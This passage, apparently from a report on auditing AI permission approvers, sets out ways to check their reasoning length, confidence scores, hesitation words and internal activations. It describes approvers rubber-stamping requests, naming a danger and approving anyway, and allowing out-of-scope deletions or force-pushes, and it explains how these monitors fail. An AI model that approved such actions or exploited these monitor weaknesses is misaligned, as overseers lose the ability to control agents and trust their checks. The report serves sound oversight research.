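Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested eight open models. Length was the strongest sign of error for a model with no reasoning training. On one test, a randomly chosen wrong answer from that model had a 96.5% chance of being longer than a randomly chosen right one. The chance was only 62% to 79% for reasoning models on multiple-choice questions, in earlier results that Althoubi reproduced. Allowing or denying a request is like answering a multiple-choice question, so these lower figures are probably the better guide to approvers. All eight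 models were open, so the results do not show whether newer closed models behave like o3.

People and models seem to differ in when they persist. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, compared successful and failed attempts at the same problems. On two of three tasks, people's successful attempts tended to be longer than their failed ones, while models' failed attempts had longer traces than their successful ones. On the third task, failed traces contained more repetition. Each model tried each problem only once, so Wang was comparing different models' attempts at a problem rather than one model's successes and failures on it.

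Unusually long approvals are therefore a sensible place to look for mistakes, but cutting the reasoning budget could make the decisions worse. Zellinger and Thomson point out that forcing a model to reason longer generally improves its answers, even though the longest traces contain more errors. They compare this to a hospital that gives its strongest medicine to its sickest patients, who may die more often even if the medicine helps.

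### The flat-slope test

Reflexive approval should leave the opposite pattern, with reasoning that stays about the same length whatever the approver is reviewing. An auditor can look for this with a regression, which estimates the effect of each feature of a request while holding the others constant:

log(reasoning tokens) = b₀ + b₁ × log(request length) + b₂ × complexity + b₃ × risk + error

Complexity could be the number of separate operations in the command. Risk could be 1 for commands that delete something or affect production systems and 0 for everything else, as long as the rating does not come from the approver. Because the model uses the logarithm of the number of reasoning tokens, b₃ describes a ratio between risky and routine requests of the same length and complexity. For example, risky requests get about twice as many reasoning tokens if b₃ is 0.69, and the same number if it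 is 0.

Suppose two approvers have each allowed the same eight requests:

| Request | Approver A's tokens | Approver B's tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Short, simple, routine | 60 | 100 |
| Long, simple, routine | 80 | 125 |
| Short, complex, routine | 85 | 105 |
| Long, complex, routine | 120 | 118 |
| Short, simple, risky | 130 | 98 |
| Long, simple, risky | 140 | 122 |
| Short, complex, risky | 190 | 102 |
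| Long, complex, risky | 220 | 124 |

Their averages are similar, at 128 tokens for A and 112 for B. The regression separates them, here with length and complexity also coded as 0 or 1:

| Comparison | Approver A | Approver B |
|---|---|---|
| Long against short | 1.24 times as many tokens | 1.21 times |
| Complex against simple | 1.49 times | 1.01 times |
| Risky against routine | 1.99 times | 0.99 times |

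Approver B writes more about longer requests, perhaps because it restates them, but its reasoning does not get longer for more complex or riskier requests. The 95% confidence interval for its risk ratio runs from 0.93 to 1.06, so even this tiny sample rules out a large effect. An auditor should always check the interval, because a slope that is "not significant" in noisy data could still be steep.

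Real traces vary much more. For several of the models in Davidson's study, the standard deviation of the token count was about as large as the mean. With that much variation, an auditor would need roughly 670 decisions, 5% of them risky, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 51% rise in tokens.

The auditor should also run the regression on approvals alone, because an approver may write more for a denial just to explain it. Leaving out denials makes the test less sensitive, since the risky requests that remain are the ones the approver found acceptable.

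None of these studies tried the test on a permission approver, so they don't show how often it would raise a false alarm. A steep slope does not rule out rubber-stamping either. The way a choice is presented can also increase reasoning. In *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning cost about three times as much when the task included a nudge towards a default option. An approver might also discuss a risk at length and still approve every request.

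### Innocent reasons for a flat slope

The log may contain too little variety. If nearly every request is a test run or a package installation, a careful approver has no reason to think longer about some than others. Auto mode's second check can have the same problem, because the flagged actions it reviews may all look risky enough to need similar amounts of reasoning.

A cap on reasoning length can also flatten the slope. If approver A had to stop at 80 tokens, its ratio for risky requests would fall from 1.99 to 1.07. Seven of its eight traces would then be exactly 80 tokens long, so an auditor should look for many traces of the same length.

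Some providers hide the reasoning or report its length only roughly. Davidson found that o3's reasoning token counts came in blocks of 64, so traces of 20 and 60 tokens could look identical. When Anthropic's servers do the review as part of the main model's requests, the review has no separate token count to analyze.

A model may also treat a class of work as easy. In *Benchmarking the Thinking Mode of Multimodal Large Language Models in Clinical Tasks* (2025), Seed1.5-VL spent few tokens on captions for medical images. Its average stayed at about 142 tokens even when the prompt told it to think carefully and not to ignore details. An operator who gives an approver a similar instruction should check whether its reasoning changes.

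Changes in average length over time can also mislead. When Zellinger and Thomson sent easy questions to a faster model, the reasoning model's average response time rose because it received harder questions. Similarly, if users add rules that allow routine commands without review, an approver's average trace may get longer even though the approver judges each request as before.

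## Can an approver's confidence scores be trusted?

Reasoning length is only indirect evidence of how hard a decision was for an approver. A confidence score looks more direct, and an auditor could use it to recheck the approvals with the lowest scores. Neither Claude Code nor Codex logs one, so an operator has to choose how to get one.

### Three kinds of confidence score

A language model gives every possible next token a probability before it picks one. If an approver's verdict is a single token, the operator can record that token's probability, for example 0.97 for "allow" and 0.03 for "block". This takes almost no extra computation, because the model calculates the probability anyway. The probability measures how strongly the model favored that token when it wrote the verdict. The model may already have reached a conclusion by then, so the probability can be close to 1 even if the reasoning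 was shaky.

Many providers withhold these probabilities. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) reports that, as of March 2026, Anthropic provided none for any Claude model and OpenAI provided them for GPT-5.4 only with reasoning turned off. A developer's forum post, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, reports that they are also unavailable when the output must follow a fixed JSON format. Google added them to Gemini in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). But *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, by the user J_Kvt, reports that those two models returned none, while the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still did. Operators who run an open-weight model can read the probabilities themselves. The method would suit auto mode's one-token first check well, but apparently only Anthropic could record the probability.

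The operator can instead ask the model for a number. One prompt in *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) requests "a confidence score (0-100) for your judgment". This works with any provider and uses a few extra tokens. However, the model generates the number as text, and it may depend on the prompt's wording. The request may also change the verdict. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) tested models on exam questions in African languages and found that a prompt asking for a confidence number and one relying on token probabilities led to the same answer only 73% of the time. An operator who adds such a request to an approver's prompt should therefore retest the approver's verdicts.

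The third kind of score comes from running the same review several times. If four runs out of five allow the request, the score is 0.8. Five runs cost five times as much as one. Operators can rerun any provider's model, although OpenAI doesn't let them adjust the randomness of its reasoning models.

Agreement between runs measures whether a verdict is stable, so a model that misses the same danger every time gets a perfect score. In *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026), agreement was no better than chance at telling correct answers from confident errors where every run was wrong. The models' stated confidence still helped somewhat to tell them apart.

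Asking several different models may not help much either. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) had three AI judges and three people rate legal reasoning. On comprehensiveness, the AI judges agreed with one another far more than the people did (0.41 against 0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement), but their ratings correlated only weakly with the people's average. That average was itself a poor standard because the people agreed so little.

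### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is the match between confidence and the share of decisions that prove right. If an approver gives 200 approvals a score of 0.9, about 180 of them should turn out to be safe. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The auditor sorts decisions into bins by confidence and calculates:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of decisions in the bin) × |average confidence − share right|

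An auditor who wants to find wrong approvals also needs discrimination, meaning that wrong approvals get lower scores than right ones. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures this as the chance that a randomly chosen right approval has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 1 means the scores separate right and wrong approvals perfectly, and 0.5 means they do no better than chance. Below 0.5, the wrong approvals tend to have the higher scores.

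Suppose an approver allows 1,000 requests, of which 50 are unsafe. Two scoring methods each give 0.99 to half of the approvals and 0.91 to the other half:

| Confidence | Approvals | Wrong approvals with score A | Wrong approvals with score B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 500 | 25 | 5 |
| 0.91 | 500 | 25 | 45 |
| Average 0.95 | 1,000 | 50 | 50 |

Both scores average 0.95, and 95% of the approvals are right. Score A has an ECE of only 0.04, but its AUROC is 0.5. An auditor who rechecked the 500 approvals with the lower score would find 25 of the 50 mistakes, the number expected in a random 500. Score B has an ECE of 0 and an AUROC of 0.71, and the same check would find 45 of the mistakes.

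An approver that allows every request can still be perfectly calibrated. If 1 request in 1,000 is unsafe and the approver always reports a confidence of 0.999, its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.

Confidence scores can also be far too high but still useful for ranking. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model estimated its chance of settling each of 87 open mathematical problems. Its average estimate was 62%, but it settled only 9 of them (10%). Its estimates still helped rank the problems, with an AUROC of 0.71. An operator can correct scores like these by mapping each one to a lower number while keeping them in order. This would not help score A, because such a mapping leaves AUROC unchanged.

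### How well do AI judges' scores work?

Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that AI judges' confidence significantly overstated how often they were right. Qi and colleagues, who work at the job site Indeed, measured discrimination. These are their AUROC figures for GPT-4.1-mini as a judge:

| The judge's task | Verdict token | Stated number | Agreement across five runs |
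|---|---|---|---|
| Is a summary consistent with the article? | 0.37 | Not reported | 0.65 |
| Does the evidence support a claim? | 0.52 | Not reported | 0.58 |
| Is an attribution in a hiring text accurate? | 0.72 | 0.63 | Not reported |
| Is a skill relevant to the job? | 0.84 | 0.61 | Not reported |
| Does a hiring text overpromise? | 0.60 | 0.74 | Not reported |

In the first two tasks, over 99% of the token probabilities were above 0.999, which Qi and colleagues link to the output's JSON format. On the summaries, wrong verdicts tended to have higher probabilities than correct ones. The same was true of three Qwen3.5 judges, whose AUROC ranged from 0.32 to 0.49. An auditor who rechecked those judges' least confident verdicts would have found fewer mistakes than one who rechecked verdicts at random.

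Studies disagree about whether token probabilities or stated numbers are better calibrated. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge compared 490 pairs of answers, and the average gap between confidence and outcome was 0.12 for stated numbers and 0.27 for token probabilities. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, the two were about equally well calibrated in English, but stated numbers had a higher expected calibration error in the African languages (0.56 against 0.43). *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that which one is better calibrated can depend on how researchers compare them, even when the answers are the same.

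*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) found that reasoning models also overstate their confidence, and that their stated scores separate right answers from wrong ones less well than a predictor that reads the model's internal activations.

### Judges that could abstain

An operator could let an approver mark requests as uncertain and send those to a person. AI judges seldom use this kind of option. Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, asked ten physicians and nine AI models to mark 19,000 answers to medical questions as correct or incorrect, or to abstain if they lacked the expertise.

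The median physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Seven of the nine models abstained on about 0.5% of answers or fewer overall, and two of these, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, never abstained. Gemini 3 Flash was the best AI judge and agreed with the physicians' majority about as often as a single physician did. But it contradicted that majority on about 12% of answers and flagged none of them as uncertain.

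The two models that abstained most, at 6.4% and 4.2%, were the smallest and least accurate. One of them abstained slightly less on harder questions. Philipp and colleagues used the lowest reasoning settings, so models might abstain more if they reasoned for longer. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tested models on answering questions rather than judging answers, and it also found that more accurate models were no better at abstaining.

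An auditor can't infer that requests were clear just because an approver never reports uncertainty. Claude Code's "no_verdict" entries record failed checks, not uncertainty.

### Auditing the errors that a score hides

In *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (October 2026), Dey, Kumar and colleagues describe a way to repair a confidence score and then look for the errors that remain. They train a separate predictor on answers with known results and use it to estimate how often new answers are right at each confidence level. They then map the old scores to new ones without changing their order. Before adopting the new scores, they compare them with the old ones on a fresh set of answers with known results, using a test that limits the risk of adopting a useless repair to 5%.

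The audit tests whether the leftover error varies with a feature of the answers, such as their topic or length. The leftover error is the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong) minus the confidence score. Dey and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns every answer a confidence of 0.8 and gets 80% right, but always fails when it has to convert minutes to hours. Its leftover errors average zero overall, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is also zero, but they average −0.8 on the conversion questions.

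An audit like this can also reject a correctly calibrated score by chance. Dey and colleagues set the intended rate of false rejections at 5% and ran the test on simulated, correctly calibrated scores. The test rejected between 4.85% and 5.90% of them across seven setups. A version that learned which features to examine rejected 6.3% in one setup, but 4.7% when they reran that setup with new random numbers.

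Detecting inaccurate confidence scores can require many cases with known answers. In one simulation, the scores were 5 points too high for half of the cases and 5 points too low for the rest. The audit detected this 13% of the time with 100 known answers, 44% with 500 and 98% with 2,000. A test based only on the scores detected it no more often than it would wrongly flag accurate scores, because the errors canceled out.

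The audit found a group of 510 answers to math problems by a small Qwen model with an average confidence of 0.92, of which only 1.2% were correct. The answers averaged 1,023.9 tokens, and the limit was 1,024. Dey and colleagues inspected 20 of the long answers, and all had hit the limit before finishing. The confidence score was based on the average likelihood of the tokens, so text that was predictable word by word scored highly even if it never reached a final answer. A rule that flagged every answer of exactly 1,024 tokens picked out almost the same group.

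These were small models doing math, but an approver's reasoning can also hit a limit. An auditor who has reviews with known answers should compare confidence with accuracy separately for those that hit the limit.

### Reading confidence in an approval log

Uniformly high confidence can have several causes. If 99.9% of approvals are safe, a well-calibrated approver's confidence should average 0.999. The JSON format might also have pushed every token probability close to 1, or the approver might be sure of everything. The auditor can conclude only that scores that vary so little are unlikely to help find mistakes. Rounding can remove even that variation, since 0.9991 and 0.999999 both become 1.00.

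An approver may also report the same confidence for test runs as for deletions of production data. As with reasoning length, auditors should compare only approvals and treat uniform scores as a reason to test the approver, not as proof of rubber-stamping. The approver might deny most dangerous requests and still write "95" every time, or it might approve risky requests only after resolving its doubts.

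The software that collects the scores can also make them more uniform. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) recorded a score of 0.5 whenever a judge failed to give a readable number, which happened in up to 21% of one judge's reviews. Many identical scores in a log could be default values like these.

If scores cluster near the decision threshold, small changes in them could reverse many verdicts. Suppose a wrong approval carries a loss of 1 and sending a request to a reliable human reviewer carries a loss of c. At a confidence of s, the expected loss from approving is 1 − s, so the operator should approve when s is at least 1 − c. If c is 0.1, the threshold is 0.9. In one of Dey and colleagues' tests, a repair lowered the highest score from 0.900015 to 0.899516, so the share of answers accepted at that threshold fell from 73% to zero.

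An auditor can measure how sensitive the verdicts are to the threshold by counting how many would change if it moved by 0.01. If many scores are just above the threshold and almost none are just below it, an approver that knows the threshold may be choosing scores to fit verdicts it has already reached. But a tendency to write round numbers such as 0.9 would look the same.

### Why scores need known answers, and need them again after an update

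Afrin and Shihab prove that nobody can guarantee calibration on new work from the scores and requests alone. If every approval in a log has the same score, the log could be identical whether 25% or 75% of the approvals are right. Any method that uses only the log would then give the same estimate in both cases, and that estimate would be wrong by at least 25 points in one of them.

For correcting confidence scores, known answers from a different task are a poor substitute for known answers from the task itself. Afrin and Shihab tested 13 judges, most of them small open models, on eight kinds of task. One common correction method made the scores worse in 34% of cases when it used known answers from another task, but in only 12% when it used 16 from the task itself.

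Sixteen ordinary approvals would be too few to check whether an approver's score distinguishes its wrong approvals from its correct ones. Auto mode's March figures imply about 17 wrong approvals in 100,000, so even a random sample of 1,000 would usually contain none, and AUROC can't be calculated without any mistakes. Planted unsafe requests can supply the mistakes, but they also make unsafe requests more common than in normal traffic, so they are better for measuring discrimination than calibration.

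Calibration can change when the mix of requests changes, even if the approver stays the same. In the table of 1,000 approvals, score B gave 0.91 to 500 approvals, of which 455 were right and 45 were wrong. If unsafe requests became twice as common, there would be about 90 wrong approvals alongside the 455 right ones, and only about 83% of the approvals scored 0.91 would be right.

A model update voids the earlier check, because the new model may use the same numbers differently. A check of auto mode's classifier made when it ran on Sonnet 4.6 would be no guide to its confidence scores on Sonnet 5. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the stated confidence of 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, so lower is better. Random guessing with a stated confidence of 25%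 would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.103, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, worse than models from the older Gemini 2.5 generation. Settings mattered too. GPT-5 scored 0.141 on low reasoning effort and 0.117 on standard.

Providers usually announce model changes, but *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) points out that outsiders rarely check whether a supposedly fixed version has stayed the same. The paper's method sends the same prompts repeatedly and compares the token probabilities, which can reveal a change as small as one extra training step. An operator can use this to detect that the model has changed, but only a new run on cases with known answers can show whether decisions scored 0.9 are still correct as often as before.

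## Can hesitation in the reasoning expose an approval that hides a conflict?

An approver's written reasoning sometimes shows why it wrongly approved an action, which a confidence score does not. In most of the wrong approvals that Anthropic examined, auto mode's classifier had identified the danger but misjudged the user's consent. An auditor could find this kind of hidden conflict by reading the reasoning trace, because it contains both the warning and the approval.

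### Seeing the danger and allowing it anyway

Following its instructions in order, the classifier compares the action with a list of block rules, looks for exceptions, and then considers what the user intended. It can therefore flag an action correctly at the first step and still wrongly approve it. In the "clean up the PR" case, it could have matched the force-push to a block rule before taking the user's request as permission for it. It may also treat one earlier approval of a similar action as standing permission. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the prompt, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

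Only some of these mistakes leave any reasoning to read. Anthropic's March figures imply that the first check, which outputs only a single token, approved about four in ten of the overeager actions that auto mode missed. The second check, which writes out its reasoning, approved the rest, only five or six actions.

Other AI judges detect a problem without letting it change their verdict. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) asked models to check claims against evidence and to answer "conflicting" when the evidence pointed both ways, with three worked examples in the prompt. Four recent models still answered "supports" or "refutes" for 21% to 48% of the 150 claims the dataset labels as conflicting.

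Xu then asked the models, in a fresh conversation, whether the evidence was two-sided. The two models whose responses passed Xu's validity checks answered yes for about two thirds of the claims they had got wrong, but for less than 12% of the claims where they had correctly chosen a side. Xu did not complete a planned human review of the dataset's labels, so some of the "wrong" verdicts may be defensible.

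In Codex, a conflict can appear in the reviewer's logged ratings of how well the user has authorized an action and how risky the action is. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, gave the reviewer 84 recorded actions that exceeded the user's intended limits, such as deleting another person's files, after adding those limits to the user's request. The reviewer gave 76 of the actions a low authorization rating. Of these, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk. Its rationale for 15 of the 16 approvals mentioned that the action was reversible or limited in scope.

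OpenAI's policy may explain part of this, since it lets medium-risk actions proceed without strong authorization. But the reviewer also blocked 14 actions with the same pair of ratings, so the ratings alone did not determine the verdict. If an operator saves both ratings, an auditor can find such approvals without reading any text.

That search would have found very little under the original requests, which didn't state the limits. The reviewer approved 77 of the 84 actions and rated 74 of those as authorized. Yang and colleagues also tested Claude Code and Alibaba's Qwen Code. Across the three products, 132 of 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor the earlier tool output. An approver that was not given a rule has no reason to express doubt about breaking it. When Yang and colleagues stated the rules, the share of these actions that the products wrongly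 approved fell from 67–92% to 8–26%.

### Where else a conflict can appear

Each form of conflict requires a different record or kind of access:

| Conflict | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| The approver names a danger and allows the action | The full reasoning text |
| A rating favors denial, but the verdict is "allow" | The ratings |
| The first check flags the action and the second allows it | Both checks' answers |
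| Repeated runs of the same review split | The exact input and a way to rerun the approver |
| The model's internal activity favors denial | The model's weights, or the provider's help |

When a second check approves an action that the first check flagged, the flag was usually a false alarm. In auto mode, the second check clears about 95% of the safe actions that the first check flags, but also about 11% of the dangerous ones. Dangerous actions are rare, and if they make up 0.1% of all actions, only about 1 in 800 of the approvals that overrule a flag would be wrong.

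Repeated runs can produce different verdicts on the same request. Yang and colleagues had Claude Code's checker judge the same 24 out-of-scope actions in three rounds, and it wrongly approved 13, 10 and 16 of them. At least six verdicts changed between the second and third rounds. Split verdicts suggest that a request was a close call, but the auditor can't tell from the split which verdict was right.

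If several models vote, a log that keeps only the majority verdict omits any dissent. Xu also tested a panel of three older models. In 13 of the 27 cases where the panel wrongly chose a side, one model had declined to choose and the other two outvoted it. Letting any single model force a "conflicting" verdict raised the share of conflicting claims that the panel recognized from 77% to 89%, but lowered its accuracy on one-sided claims from 78% to 67%.

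An auditor could use a second model to search a long log for approvals that contradict their reasoning. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) used GPT-4o to compare code reviewers' explanations with their verdicts and mark each pair as consistent, contradictory or unclear. The model was instructed not to judge the code itself. One type of contradiction was a "yes" verdict with an explanation that supported "no".

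This method would probably overlook the typical miss that Anthropic describes. If the approver wrote that the user had asked for a cleanup, its explanation supports "allow". The auditor could instead have the second model identify the danger the approver named and the user's words that the approver took as consent. A person could then check whether those words cover the action.

### The hedge-to-verify ratio

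A simpler approach is to count hesitation markers, words or patterns such as "might" or "wait" that may signal doubt. *SELFDOUBT* (Pandey, Raghu and Pandey, 2026) compares the number of hedges, which express doubt, with the number of verification markers, such as "let me check".

They build the two lists of markers in three steps:

1. Several language models suggest words for doubt and for checking, five times each. The researchers keep the words that most of the models suggest consistently.
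2. An embedding model, which represents words as numbers so that similar meanings are close together, removes the words that fit poorly. The ten best on each list become the starting set.
3. For each reasoning model, the researchers collect phrases of one to three words that appear in at least 9 of 90 sample traces. They add a phrase to a list if its meaning is clearly closer to that list than to the other.

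None of these steps requires knowing which answers were right. The score for a trace is:

hedge-to-verify ratio = h / (v + 1)

Here h is the number of hedges and v is the number of verification markers. Adding 1 avoids division by zero when there are no verification markers.

Suppose a user asks an agent to "free up disk space", and the agent proposes deleting a folder called "exports". The approver writes:

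> This might delete reports that someone needs. Perhaps the user only meant temporary files. Let me check the request. It mentions disk space, which could include this folder. Allow.

The hedges are "might", "perhaps" and "could", and the only verification marker is "let me check". The ratio is 3 / (1 + 1), or 1.5. If the approver had also written "let me verify that", the ratio would have fallen to 1, whether or not it verified anything.

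The full SELFDOUBT score also uses the model's stated confidence. Suppose this model's ratio averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and its confidence averages 90% with a standard deviation of 5 points. Its ratio here is then two standard deviations worse than usual. If its stated confidence is 95%, that is one standard deviation better than usual, and the score is −2 + 1 = −1. This is below the default threshold of 0, so the approval would go to someone for review.

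Now suppose the approver had written:

> This deletes the only copy of the customer reports. The user asked for more disk space, so the deletion is authorized. Allow.

This text contains no hedges, so its ratio is 0 and SELFDOUBT would accept the approval immediately. But the approver made the mistake Anthropic describes, because it named a serious danger and took a vague request as consent.

Pandey and colleagues tested the method on 5,455 answers by seven models to multiple-choice questions. About a quarter of the traces contained no hedges, and 96.1% of those answers were correct, compared with about 80.5% of all answers. The ratio alone had an AUROC of 0.75, about the same as stated confidence and better than reasoning length (0.70). The combined score reached 0.79. A method that ran each model ten times and measured how much its answers differed in meaning scored 0.74.

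The models differed widely in how often they hedged. 53% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's traces contained no hedges, compared with under 1% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. The three commercial models tested returned only summaries of their reasoning, and the ratio's AUROC was slightly lower for them than for models with full traces (0.73 against 0.77).

The ratio is probably more useful to an auditor for deciding which approvals to skip. The published figures imply that about 95% of wrong answers and 70% of correct ones contained a hedge. Suppose the same pattern held for the approvals that auto mode's first check had flagged, where about 1 in 800 is unsafe. Then about 1 in 590 of those with a hedge would be unsafe, which is barely an improvement, compared with about 1 in 4,800 of those without one. Nobody has tested whether the pattern holds for approvals, and the "customer reports" trace suggests one way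 it could fail.

### Tentative wording and wrong answers

A study of classroom transcripts is closer to an approver's work, because the models had to apply written definitions to ambiguous behavior. In *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*, Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet label what teachers were doing in math lessons, such as restating a student's idea or asking for reasons. The models briefly explained each label, and human experts' labels served as the right answers.

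Across 30,300 labels, explanations for wrong labels contained more tentative words, such as "might" and "could". Explanations for correct labels contained more causal words, such as "because" (0.18 per 100 words, compared with 0.12). Contrasting words such as "but" and "however" were about equally common in both.

Ahtisham and colleagues then trained a program to predict from an explanation's words whether the label was right. It was correct 81% of the time on labels not used in training. However, they split the labels between training and testing at random, and several models had labeled the same remarks. The training data may therefore have included other explanations of the remarks used in testing, which could have made the task easier. The program also performed worse on Claude's labels than on those from GPT-5 and o3, which suggests that a method that works for one approver could miss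 more errors by another.

A tentative word can describe the subject under discussion rather than express doubt about the verdict. In one of the study's examples, Gemini wrote that a teacher was clarifying the idea that a measurement "might not be the whole volume". Ahtisham and colleagues treat this as a sign of uncertainty, but "might" seems to belong to the idea being taught. An approver that writes "this might delete production data" may likewise be describing a risk rather than expressing doubt about its verdict, and the sentence matters to an audit because it names that risk.

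Fixed word lists cause similar problems. *Smart Picks in the Dark* (2026) gives the example "x is positive but less than 1", where "but" does not signal a change of mind. A model can also write "This result violates the constraint" and abandon an approach without using any word on the list.

Other studies have found a weaker link between hedging and errors. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so about three quarters of the wrong answers contained no hedge. As a predictor of errors, hedging had an AUROC of only 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. These figures are for hedging in answers, and reasoning text may contain more. After accounting for length, Wang found more hedges in the reasoning behind wrong answers on one set of tasks but no significant difference on another.

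*Wrong with Confidence* also included questions that didn't specify what they referred to, just as "clean up old branches" doesn't specify which branches. Models tried to answer 471 of these questions. They stated their assumptions or pointed out that something was missing before answering in only 27 cases. An approver that silently guesses what the user meant would leave no hesitation for an auditor to find.

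Models can even be unusually confident when they are wrong. In *TrigReason*, Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built a system that switches from a small model to a larger one when the small model uses words such as "wait" or "hmm" in several steps in a row. But when they examined the small models' failures on competition math problems, 94.6% of the clearly wrong steps were "overconfident", compared with 38.1% of all steps. A step was overconfident if the model gave more than 85% of its words or word fragments a probability above about 95%. They therefore added a second trigger that calls the larger model when the small model's confidence is too high.

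### Doubts that come after the decision

A model's reasoning can also express doubt after its answer is effectively settled. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) tested this by cutting off a model's reasoning after each sentence and making the model answer immediately. They looked for the sentence that produced the largest jump in the model's confidence, which they call the commitment boundary. For one model on math problems, this jump was typically 4.6 times as large as the next largest, so the model's answer seemed to settle suddenly.

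The boundary often came early, typically after 13% to 23% of the reasoning for Gemma 4 and 43% to 68% for gpt-oss-20b, depending on the test. Sentences that began with words such as "wait", "but" and "check" were about as common after the boundary as before it, and no marker shifted in the same direction for all three models tested.

Scalena and colleagues also changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning. When they altered 20% of the numbers before the boundary and made the model answer at that point, it kept its original answer in 61% of runs. When they altered 20% of the numbers after the boundary and left the earlier reasoning intact, it kept its answer in 95%. When they altered 50%, it kept its answer in 27% and 72% of runs respectively, so the later text had some influence.

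The tests excluded problems that the models could already solve without reasoning, and covered math, logic and science but no agent tasks. Forcing an early answer may make a model commit sooner than it otherwise would. Approvers could behave differently from the models tested, especially if they check one rule at a time.

Still, if an approver writes "wait, the user only mentioned local branches" and then allows the deletion, an auditor can't tell from that sentence alone whether the objection could have changed the verdict. An operator with an open-weight approver could find out by repeating the cutting test with "allow" and "block" as the possible answers. If the answer changed from "block" to "allow" just after the approver cited the user's request, the sentence citing it probably decided the verdict. The test needs an extra run for every sentence, so it suits a few suspicious approvals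 better than a whole log.

### How training changes the meaning of "wait"

The meaning of a hesitation marker also depends on how developers trained the model. Kou, Hou and colleagues traced "wait" through the training of open models in *Inherited, Not Invented* (October 2026). They gave each model the opening steps of a math solution, either all correct or with one arithmetic error inserted, and recorded whether a marker such as "wait" or "hmm" appeared in the next two sentences.

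The study treated the marker as an alarm and measured it with d' and the criterion, the same measures used for an approver. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, raised d' from 0.57 to 1.09 in one model, OLMo-3 7B. The criterion fell from 0.11 to −0.24, so the markers appeared more often after both correct steps and errors.

| | "Wait" after an error | "Wait" after correct steps |
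|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 47.1% | 19.9% |
| After reinforcement learning | 73.7% | 25.4% |

After training, "wait" was 2.9 times as likely to appear after an incorrect step as after a correct one, up from 2.4 times. Most of its uses could still be false alarms. If 1 step in 20 contained an error, only about 13% of the steps that prompted a "wait" would be wrong.

The training method made a large difference. When developers fine-tuned OLMo-3 on examples before reinforcement learning, the alarm changed much less. Some models that never learned "wait" from their training data became far better at math without using it. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B's score on a math test, for example, rose from 10.8% to 91.4%, but the model wrote "wait" only 4 times in about 2.4 million tokens, so the word's absence did not show that the model was either certain or careless.

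Kou and colleagues recommend measuring what a marker means for each version of a model. Otherwise, an auditor who compared auto mode's hesitation before and after the change from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5 could mistake a difference in vocabulary for a difference in care. Sampling settings also affect how often a marker appears. The trained OLMo-3 model used "wait" 76.5 times per 1,000 tokens at a less random setting, compared with about 13 at the usual one.

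Having another model label the hesitation may not solve the problem. One AI judge's labels showed the share of OLMo-3's sentences that revised earlier work falling from 26.0% to 12.9% during training. Human experts who labeled the same sentences found that it rose from 1.3% to 15.9%, and a second AI judge's labels also showed a rise. An auditor who uses a model to search for contradictions should therefore check a sample of its labels by hand.

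### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers often study a model with probes, small programs trained to recognize patterns in its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Scalena and colleagues trained probes to tell whether a model had no answer yet, a temporary answer or its final one. On the math test used for training, the probes detected the final answer at or shortly after the commitment boundary in 62% to 98% of traces, depending on the model. On three other tests, the range was 69% to 99%. In the worst case, a probe signaled a final answer too early in 21% of traces.

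These probes could help an auditor tell whether an approver expressed a doubt before or after it settled on a verdict, but not which verdict it settled on. Scalena and colleagues describe work by Boppana and colleagues (2026) in which probes could detect a model's answer to a multiple-choice question before the model wrote it. A similar probe for "allow" and "block" might show that an approver was heading for "block" until late in its reasoning. The auditor would still have to distinguish a hidden conflict from a sensible change of mind.

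Activations can also show that something irrelevant has influenced a judge. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) had models score answers from 1 to 10, with and without cues that should not affect the score, such as a note that 87% of reviewers had found the answer unhelpful. For each kind of cue, they compared the activations with and without it and identified a direction, a consistent pattern of change that went with the lower scores.

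They then tested whether the direction affected the scores. Adding it to the activations for an ordinary answer lowered the score, as the cue had, and subtracting it when the cue was present largely restored the original score. Random changes of the same size had less than about a tenth of the effect. The direction was therefore enough to change the scores, though the researchers do not claim that the bias works only through it.

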